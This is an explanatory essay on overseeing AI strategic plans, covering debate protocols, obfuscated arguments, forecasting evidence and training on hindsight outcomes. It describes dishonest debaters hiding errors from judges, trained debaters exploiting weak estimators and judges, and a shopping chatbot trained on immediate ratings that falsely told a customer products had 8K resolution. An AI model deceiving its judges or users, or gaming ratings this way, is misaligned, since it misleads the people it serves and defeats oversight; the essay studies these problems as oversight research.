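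Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to problems in which an AI system proposes a plan and gives a long argument that the plan will have the desired result. They call these problems arguably the most important for safety. Their theorem covers such a plan as long as people could have verified the whole argument themselves, given enough time and careful thought. People could verify the parts about the contract and the delivery records this way, but not the part about the rival's behaviour in year six, however long they thought.

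A protocol that uses one AI system instead of two still needs a reliable source of answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover, but these too verify computations that consult an outside source, called an oracle. In debate, the oracle usually stands for human judgement, but it can also include search results or sensor readings.

### When the source can give only a probability

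Irving and colleagues found that their halving method fails for simulations that include chance. A dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. Suppose the planner simulates ten years of pump sales and gives the company a result from the best fifth of the range every year. One such year is unremarkable, but ten in a row have a chance of about one in ten million if the years are independent.

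In this example, an opponent could point out the run of good years. Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always such a giveaway. An opponent could also present a second simulation with a different ending, but a dishonest debater could do the same against an honest, typical simulation. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues offers a partial solution. At each uncertain step, one debater states a probability and the other may object. If it objects, the judge consults the oracle many times and compares how often each answer comes up with the stated probability. The number of consultations grows with the square of *K*, a limit on how far small errors in the oracle's probabilities can shift the final answer. The published constants are adequate for a proof but impractical to use, since they require about twenty million samples even when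 *K* = 1. For outcomes in year six, not even one sample is available before the board decides.

The judge could ask many people what they expect the rival to do, but that would measure their opinions. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to combine studies of whether caffeine improves students' learning. One debater predicts that three quarters of human raters will find a serious flaw in a particular study. If the other debater objects, raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share is close enough to three quarters. This makes sense when careful human judgement is the standard. But if 40% of a thousand raters say that the rival will outbid the company, the directors may still know very little about what the rival will do.

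The theorem also leaves out cases where the evidence is fairly even. It covers questions for which the checking procedure answers yes with probability above two thirds when the claim is true and below one third when it is false. If the move pays off whenever the rival stays away, the eight past cases suggest a 62.5% chance of success, which lies between the two limits. The debaters could argue instead about whether the chance is above 50%, but the judge would still need a way to measure it.

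### An error that neither side can find

Debate can fail even when every answer already exists. The halving method works only if the honest debater can tell which half of the argument contains the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but the dishonest one claims it is and splits the claim into parts: there is no factor in the first fifth of the range, none in the second fifth, and so on. At least one part must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

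Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after running debates between people about physics questions. A debater could often build a long case for a wrong answer in which an equally skilled opponent knew a step was wrong but couldn't find it. The opponent can tell the judge that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument. If the case for the new foundry has 200 steps and one of them is false, a director who checks 20 at random has a one in ten chance of finding it.

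A debater can use this trick without advanced mathematics. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is not, so exactly one of them is wrong, but nobody can tell which.

Statements about the future are well suited to this. The planner could assert that the rival will be short of cash in year six, and that if so, the move will be profitable. A critic might have excellent evidence that the move won't be profitable, such as a long record of similar moves that lost money, and still be unable to tell which assertion is false. More computing power would eventually expose the false part in the prime number example, but here the critic would have to wait six years.

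One remedy is to make the planner write out the complete argument in a form people can check, as the 2023 protocol requires. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning was short. Exploring a single path through an argument was meant to avoid writing out the rest.

### Betting on where the error is

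Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, changes the critic's task. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That part becomes the next claim to split. After each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

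Suppose Alice makes five claims and one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that each has a one in five chance of being false. Alice can't do better than pick a claim at random, so she will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only a fifth. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate will be off by at most a twenty-fifth. So Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

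Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low with computing effort not much greater than hers. Their guarantee for an honest Alice has two conditions. She must be able to answer every question in her own breakdown, and the breakdown must be *stable*. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the whole may be wrong with a probability of at most

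ρ × ε,

where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small. (This definition comes from a 2026 revision, which corrects an error in the first version's main theorem.)

One of the paper's examples is a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to reverse their findings to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of ten claims to be true is more fragile. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the argument has a 10% chance of failing, so ρ is 10. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the depth of the breakdown. With a depth of five, that minimum is 1/4,096 for the drug example and one in a million for the ten claims, and learning from a signal that weak takes a great many debates.

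Several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument more stable, provided people can tell that they are independent. Business plans often have little independent evidence. The foundry has to stay in business, hold its price and keep its quality up, and a single failure can spoil the plan.

The protocol gives a dishonest prover no reason to hide errors, but it may also reject a sound argument that happens to be fragile. Barnes made this point in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Barnes argued that an overseer could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was recognising the good ones among them, and Barnes didn't think the protocol did this for the original examples.

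Irving added in the same discussion that Alice and Bob must have similar abilities, and that Bob should be able to see what Alice sees. If Alice is the stronger model, she may be able to work through an argument that Bob can't follow. The protocol therefore requires the planner and the critic to be close in ability, even if the human judge is far behind both.

Even a small gap wouldn't help with the foundry. Today no honest prover can answer the question about the rival, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an honest case for moving would win. The comparison in the last round would also be against people's current beliefs about year six.

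*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that debate could help make a very capable system safe if researchers solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, obtain good human judgements and ensure that training explores enough possibilities. Its conclusion covers only low-stakes settings, so it would not extend to closing the two factories.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

In early debate experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which digit a handwritten image showed. The programs took turns revealing six pixels to an image classifier, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. Results from later work with language models were less consistent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that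 debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, debate did not reliably beat asking the judge directly.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer and replied to questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

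This is evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but the result is modest for anyone who wants to rely on the verdict, since guessing would be right half the time and the judges were still wrong in more than two cases out of five. Pooling votes helped, and groups that weighted each member's vote by confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3% accuracy. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, so a board might do better to vote in writing before it talks.

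The results for AI judges varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of one model had to reach agreement after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges had planted beliefs, many of them false, so the totals are weak evidence of how such models would normally perform. The difference between the panels is still a reason not to fill an AI review committee with copies of the same system.

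Prover-estimator debate has worked less well in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text, with stronger models judging the final claims. The two systems settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than learning to reason truthfully.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, and argue that small scale is not the whole explanation. But they started from a model with only about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They also trained the estimator to match the judges' labels, whereas in the theory Bob just tries to keep Alice's reward down. The experiment shows that a proof about perfect play doesn't guarantee successful training, but it doesn't show how a much stronger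 pair would do.

Training with other forms of debate has produced better results. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and others in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They cite another by Wells and others in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, although the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

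All these methods still face a problem when the planner is more capable than whoever checks its plans. Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

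In the experiments with digits, science facts and reading passages, the right answer existed when the judge decided, so a good debater could know it and lead the judge to it. Carro and colleagues also report a 2026 finding by Elasky and others that, when debaters have no private information, debate helps only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters may have little advantage over an experienced director in predicting the rival's decision in year six. Researchers could test this by comparing the accuracy of judges' probabilities before and after debates on questions that events will settle within a few months, but the results would provide little evidence about predictions six years ahead.

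### The question that decides the matter

Although the board can't answer the question about the rival, it can work out how much depends on it. If the rival leaves the foundry alone, the move gains £2.8 million over ten years. Suppose that if the rival takes the capacity, the company has to return to its old foundry on worse terms and ends the ten years £1.6 million worse off than if it had never moved. If *p* is the chance that the rival does this, the expected gain in millions of pounds is

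2.8 × (1 − *p*) − 1.6 × *p* = 2.8 − 4.4*p*.

The move is worth making, on average, if *p* is below about 64%. The past rate of 37.5% gives an expected gain of £1.15 million, but the range of 9% to 76% extends above 64%. The rate of faulty casings matters much less, since the expected gain would still be about £340,000 if 3 in every 100 were faulty instead of 2. The directors therefore have little reason to spend another month on delivery records.

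The calculation covers only the possibilities someone listed. The first split leaves out no money, because every cost or saving has to appear somewhere in the company's profit, but the splits below it may omit something. For example, the chemist's new coating would also mean the company needed far fewer casings, but an assistant estimating demand would have had no particular reason to ask about coatings.

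The company can try to change the plan to address the risk it knows about. It could ask the foundry for the right to renew the contract at £85 after year five. At a 37.5% chance, the threat from the rival costs the company £1.65 million on average, so a right that removed the threat would be worth up to that much. The directors could then read the renewal clause instead of predicting what the rival will do, although the foundry could still go bankrupt before year six.

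## How far ahead people and AI systems can predict

Moving to the new foundry is worthwhile if the chance of a rival taking the capacity in year six is below about 64%. The estimate from the eight past cases is 37.5%. A skilled forecaster or an AI system might give the directors a better estimate, but the directors would need a reason to trust it.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives the rival a 40% chance of taking the capacity, there are two possible scores:

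- The rival takes it: (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.
- The rival leaves it alone: (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16.

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters average their scores over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Researchers like the rule because a forecaster who believes an event has a 40% chance gets the best expected score by answering 40%.

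A forecaster can get a good (low) score on rare events without knowing anything about them. If 2 countries in 100 change their borders in a given period, someone who answers 0% for every country scores 0.02. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares them with a forecast made without using the content of the questions.

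Telling a good forecaster from a mediocre one takes many results. Suppose the true chance is 37.5% on every question, and one forecaster always says 37.5% while another always says 50%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by an average of about 0.016 per question, but the standard deviation of the difference on a single question is nearly eight times that. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 240 independent questions.

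A forecaster whose questions settle within three months could collect dozens of results in a year or two, but someone who starts making twenty-year forecasts at thirty gets the first result at fifty. Those long-range forecasts also cover the same stretch of history, so one war or recession can make dozens of them wrong at once. Their results are then much weaker evidence of the forecaster's skill than results from dozens of independent questions.

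Few old forecasts are usable as a substitute for waiting to see whether new ones come true. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many were too vague to score. It also notes that, even when a forecast was precise, the agency that measured the relevant quantity may have stopped doing so.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored answers to precise questions that Philip Tetlock had asked at least 25 years earlier. In 1988, 13 people gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered a similar list, along with 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. Fifteen of the participants had worked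 on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group had written about border disputes or secession.

The table gives their Brier scores. The base-rate forecast assigns every country the same probability, the share of countries that actually changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this forecast is a fairly demanding benchmark.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: base rate | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
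|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Every column gets worse with time, but part of the reason is that more happens in 25 years than in 5, and the base-rate forecast gets worse too. It is more informative to ask how much of the base-rate forecast's error people managed to remove. On borders they removed about a third of it at five and ten years, and only about an eighth at 25. The nuclear experts removed about two thirds at ten years and still removed half at 25. (These fractions come from rounded scores, so they are rough.)

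The nuclear experts could distinguish countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers from those that would not. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country made such a declaration and 9% to the cases in which none did. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

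Expertise helped in predicting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. The commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023) suggests that this is because proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss important things. If that is right, a corrosion engineer is probably worth consulting about how the pump maker's seals will hold up in year eight, but the pump maker should be less confident that an industry veteran can predict a rival's bid.

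I would be wrong to call this strong evidence, given how few events it rests on.

 

Three countries account for all the nuclear declarations in the data. Tetlock and his co-authors chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, so the results provide little evidence about faster-moving ones such as markets or technology. However, participants spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and more careful work might have produced better scores.

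A single event can also reverse the ranking of forecasters. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had happened, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. They add that nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the true risk was negligible or as high as 5% a year. Even at 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack.

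### Three years ahead in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A newer project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, will eventually provide more results. In 2022, 169 people answered its questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were specialists and some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, so its longest horizon is about three years.

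Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

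The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. When trends broke, people expected too little progress in some cases and too much in others. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

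Forecasters struggled to beat a straight-line extrapolation over three years, while Tetlock's nuclear experts clearly beat the base rate over 25 years. This suggests that the subject of a forecast can matter as much as the number of years ahead. It doesn't show that long forecasts are easier, because the two sets of forecasts were compared with different baselines.

In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero. An overseer therefore can't use forecasters' records up to 2025 to choose between an optimist and a pessimist about 2100. It is still unknown whether accurate short-term forecasters will also be accurate in the long term. The next batch of questions settles in 2030 and will give a first indication over about eight years.

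### AI forecasters over a few months

AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters on short-term questions, and most of the improvement came within about a year. The best-known open contest is the forecasting site Metaculus's Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes it as about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville has worked with Preseen, and had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. AI systems took the top two places when the cup ended in September. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's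 *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck. Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

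| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.25%, too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

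The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 from a separate benchmark. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*, objecting that a system that anchors its forecasts to market prices will change them whenever the market moves, including when the market overreacts to news. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable. It applies less to the Metaculus comparison, in which professionals and bots answered the same questions at about the same time.

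All these questions have short horizons. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and every question that season was settled between January and May. The current cup runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). No language model has a ten-year forecasting record, because none could do this work ten years ago.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plots models' Brier scores against the time left before an event settles. Both models and betting markets generally became more accurate as the event approached. Some models beat the market at longer lead times, but the market overtook them near the end because its prices reflected breaking news faster. This is mildly encouraging for a board deciding about year six, since forecasts that far ahead don't depend on breaking news. But results from the last weeks of a betting market are very weak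 evidence about accuracy over six years.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI help makes people better forecasters. In an experiment with 991 people, access to an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. A more recent experiment by Kanis and others found that using a language model changed how broadly people thought about strategic decisions but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when they were short of time. As models improve, people may become the less accurate forecasters, and the gain from combining the two could disappear.

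### Judging ventures and running simulated businesses

Business strategy is harder to test than elections or car deliveries, since few companies publish their plans for others to score. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) instead used Kickstarter, a site where people pay for products that don't exist yet. They asked models and people to predict which of 30 American technology projects, all still raising money, would raise the most. They registered the predictions before the results were known, and every project had launched after the models' training data ended.

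Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. It worked from summaries of about 500 words that left out the project's name and the money raised so far. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera without any software.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
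|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

Random guessing would put half the pairs in the right order. The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), while its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Neither pooling forecasts nor combining people with models beat Gemini alone. Claude models came near the bottom of the AI ranking despite doing well on most general tests, so a board can't assume that the most capable model overall also ranks ventures best.

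This is good evidence that models can pick out promising proposals better than many managers can. But it covers only a few weeks, and the outcome predicted is the amount of money raised, which depends heavily on whether a description appeals to backers. A project can raise a lot of money and never deliver the product. The pump maker's service contracts, by contrast, have to sell and then make money for years.

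The study differs from a board's choice of strategy in two more ways that matter. All 30 projects went ahead, so Csaszar and colleagues could compare each prediction with a result, while a company that chooses one strategy never learns how the others would have done. The project creators also didn't write their Kickstarter pages to score well with Gemini. If a planner learns to write strategies that an AI evaluator rates highly, the evaluator's accuracy may fall below 79%.

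Some strategy researchers also doubt that success at predicting typical ventures would extend to unusual ones. Felin and Zenger, whose work Csaszar and colleagues discuss, argue that innovative strategies come more from new theories about a business than from calculation, and a system trained on existing text might miss the turning points that matter most. Thirty projects are too few to settle this because they may not include a strange idea that turned out to be right.

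*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has language models run a simulated vending machine over months of simulated time. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but the models of early 2025 sometimes misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and then failed to recover.

That tests persistence, because the model has to keep track of its affairs over thousands of steps, as any system carrying out a long plan must. The test requires much less foresight, because the program fixes how customers respond and the model can change a price and check the next day's sales. Csaszar and colleagues make a similar point about a business simulation by Allen and McDonald, which measures performance against predefined payoffs. A simulation of the pump business would include the chemist's new coating only if its designers had thought of it.

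### Scoring a forecast without waiting

Checking a forecaster's accuracy against outcomes can take six years, so researchers have looked for ways to score forecasters without knowing the outcomes.

One is to check whether a forecaster's answers fit together. If a planner gives a rival a 20% chance of entering the market within five years and expects the risk to stay constant, it should give

1 − (1 − 0.2)² = 36%

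for ten years and about 67% for 25. An answer of 15% for ten years would be impossible, because the first five years are part of the ten. A director can find such errors without knowing anything about the rival. Fluri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models With Consistency Checks*, propose this kind of test for systems that may be more capable than the people evaluating them.

Consistency checks can miss errors because consistent answers can all be wrong. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of building the bomb. The other puts survival at 90% and the bomb at 20%. Both sets of answers are consistent, but at least one of the forecasters badly misunderstands North Korea. A planner trained to pass consistency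 checks could likewise learn to give consistent answers without learning anything about the world.

Another method pays forecasters for agreeing with other good forecasters. Either each person predicts what a skilled group will say, or a market pays early participants according to how close their forecasts were to those of later participants. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan et al., 2023) describes a version of this method. The payment encourages careful thought if thinking carefully about the question is the easiest way to predict what careful people will conclude.

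But paying forecasters to match others' predictions also rewards shared mistakes. In 2022, someone paid to match the superforecasters on the mathematical olympiad question would have earned nearly full marks by answering 2%, even though that forecast turned out to be almost as wrong as possible. AI forecasters may be more likely than people to share mistakes. In the Kickstarter tournament, rankings from most of the GPT-5 models correlated with one another at 0.80 or more, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that any of them was right.

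The method closest to a real test is to ask a model about past events whose outcomes it doesn't know. *Hindcast* (2026) replays old betting markets to models and limits them to information available on a chosen date, which gives thousands of results immediately. In principle, developers could train a model only on text from before 1997, ask it Tetlock's questions, and calculate its 25-year Brier score the same afternoon.

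The main danger is that knowledge of the outcome leaks into the forecast. *Hindcast* instructs a model working without search to use only what people could have known at the time, but a model can't reliably ignore something it learned in training. Search tools may also return a page that has an old date but contains newer text. If a forecaster whose true Brier score is 0.20 already knows the answers to a tenth of the questions, its score improves to 0.18, a gain as large as the whole advantage that people had over the base rate when forecasting borders 25 years ahead.

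Training only on older text removes most of this problem but creates others. There is less text to learn from, so the model will be weaker than a current one, and its score may be a poor guide to what current models could do. The question writers also know what later became important, so asking a 1997 model about secession in one particular province already gives it a hint. *Hindcast* sets its cutoff at the day before each market closes, so it mostly measures prediction one day ahead. Training on older text also doesn't add events to test on, so even a perfect 1997 model would be scored on the same three nuclear declarations as everyone else.

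### Which limits better models can move

Some errors come from the forecaster, and better models should reduce them. People forget base rates, misjudge how risk accumulates and give different answers to the same question on different days. Averaging many forecasts reduces that inconsistency, and in Tetlock's data it helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. A capable model could also read every corrosion study and every rival's accounts, which no director has time to do. The bots' scores rose from −20 to nearly zero within about a year, which shows that much of their earlier error came from the bots themselves.

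Other errors arise because small differences grow. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring today's conditions multiplies until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would allow about ten more doublings, extending the forecast by only about 20 days. Better models and instruments still help, but each further week is harder to gain than the last.

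Some things about the future remain predictable despite chaos. Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters to structural engineers, who can identify which houses are at risk of sliding down a hill but not when they will slide. Similarly, the pump maker can work out whether it would survive a recession even if it can't predict the year of the next one.

The rival's bid is also difficult to predict because its managers haven't decided yet. A forecaster can study their habits and finances, and the cases in which rivals outbid a company show that such choices follow some pattern. But the decision may depend on people the rival hasn't hired yet, or on what the pump maker does in the meantime. If the managers use their own forecasting system, they may also change their plans because they know what others expect.

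It is hard to tell whether forecasters have reached the limit of their own ability or the limit of what anyone could predict. On questions about borders, experts and non-experts both scored 0.15 at 25 years. Perhaps nobody could have done better, or perhaps both groups missed something that a more capable forecaster would have found. The similar scores of professionals and bots in 2026 are ambiguous in the same way. If new models clearly outperform people on the same kind of question, people hadn't reached the limit of what can be predicted, but similar scores over a long period wouldn't prove that they had.

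An excellent forecaster might study everything available about the rival's decision and still answer 40%, and a careless one might give the same figure after a minute's thought. The directors could prefer the excellent forecaster because of its record over three months, but they couldn't tell the two apart from these answers alone.

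## Training AI on predicted, simulated or real outcomes

Suppose the pump maker's AI supplier wants to train a better planner. It needs a score for every strategy the planner writes during training, but a strategy's ten-year profit won't be known for ten years. The supplier could instead base the score on an evaluator's prediction of how the strategy will turn out, a judgement of a simulated outcome, or as much of the real outcome as it has time to wait for. It could also train the planner on work that shows results within weeks and hope that what it learns carries over to ten-year strategies.

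Errors in a training score do more damage than errors in a single forecast, because an AI planner tries thousands of strategies in training and learns to repeat whatever scored well.

### What people expect and what they get

Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings that people, or AI systems standing in for them, give as soon as a conversation ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that such a rating is partly a prediction of how the advice will turn out. For example, a shopper who has just taken advice about a television is pleased with it because they expect to like the television.

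The paper separates two quantities. Let *U* be the total benefit a person gets from what happens after the conversation, with later benefits counting for less. Then

foresight value = the average of *U* over what the person now believes about the world,

hindsight value = the average of *U* over what a separate simulator believes about the world.

The chatbot can change the person's beliefs by talking to them, but it can't influence the simulator this way if the developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input. For example, suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a shopper and an unsuitable one −1, and the television on offer is unsuitable. If the chatbot persuades the shopper that there is a 90% chance it will suit them, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the simulator has accurate information about the product, its estimate of the hindsight value is −1.

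Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. Each customer chose among three products, and only the chatbot could see the full table of features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the feature they needed scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying £1,200 when a £900 product would have done scored 0.75. A larger language model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings for training.

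A small Llama 2 model trained on immediate ratings received a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average true score fell to −0.71. In one conversation, it told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the three televisions had it, when none did. The same model trained on simulated outcomes had a rating of 0.41, but its customers' average true score was 0.18.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of a Llama 3 model. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought. A return counted as regret.

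| What the model trained on | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A shop that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two models and would have slightly preferred the worse one. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the model trained on hindsight. For the model trained on immediate ratings, there was no significant correlation (p = 0.47), which suggests that training on the ratings had made them a less reliable measure of true utility.

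The directors' approval of a strategy is also an immediate rating. If the supplier trains a planner on such approval, the training rewards it for making the directors hopeful about year seven, whether or not that hope is justified. The shopping study is good evidence for this danger, but weaker evidence that simulation would prevent it in business strategy, because the outcome in the shop was a fact about an existing product.

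### Why an imperfect simulator can help, and where it fails

A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to remove the reward for raising false hopes. Suppose it misclassifies one product in five at random. Ignoring price, advice that leads to a suitable purchase scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and advice that leads to an unsuitable one scores −0.6. Honest advice still scores higher on average, because lying to the customer doesn't make the simulator more likely to rate the product as suitable.

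Liang and colleagues checked this by replacing the large simulator with the small chatbot's underlying model. The customers' true score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate ratings.

Random errors in the simulator are easier to deal with than systematic ones. The chatbot can't change the simulator's assumptions, but it can influence what the customer buys, which determines which assumptions matter. If the simulator always overrates one brand, training will reward the chatbot for recommending that brand.

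The same thing could happen with the pump maker's service contracts. Suppose the simulator assumes that 95% of customers renew each year when the true figure will be 90%. Of 1,000 contracts, it predicts that 950 will remain after one year and 599 after ten, when the true numbers will be 900 and 349. Every strategy that relies on service contracts then looks better than it is, and training produces more of them. An evaluator who studies the simulated tenth year sees a healthy business and sincerely approves. The company would discover the error in its first renewals, but only after adopting the strategy. Other errors, such as leaving out the chemist's new coating, wouldn't show until later.

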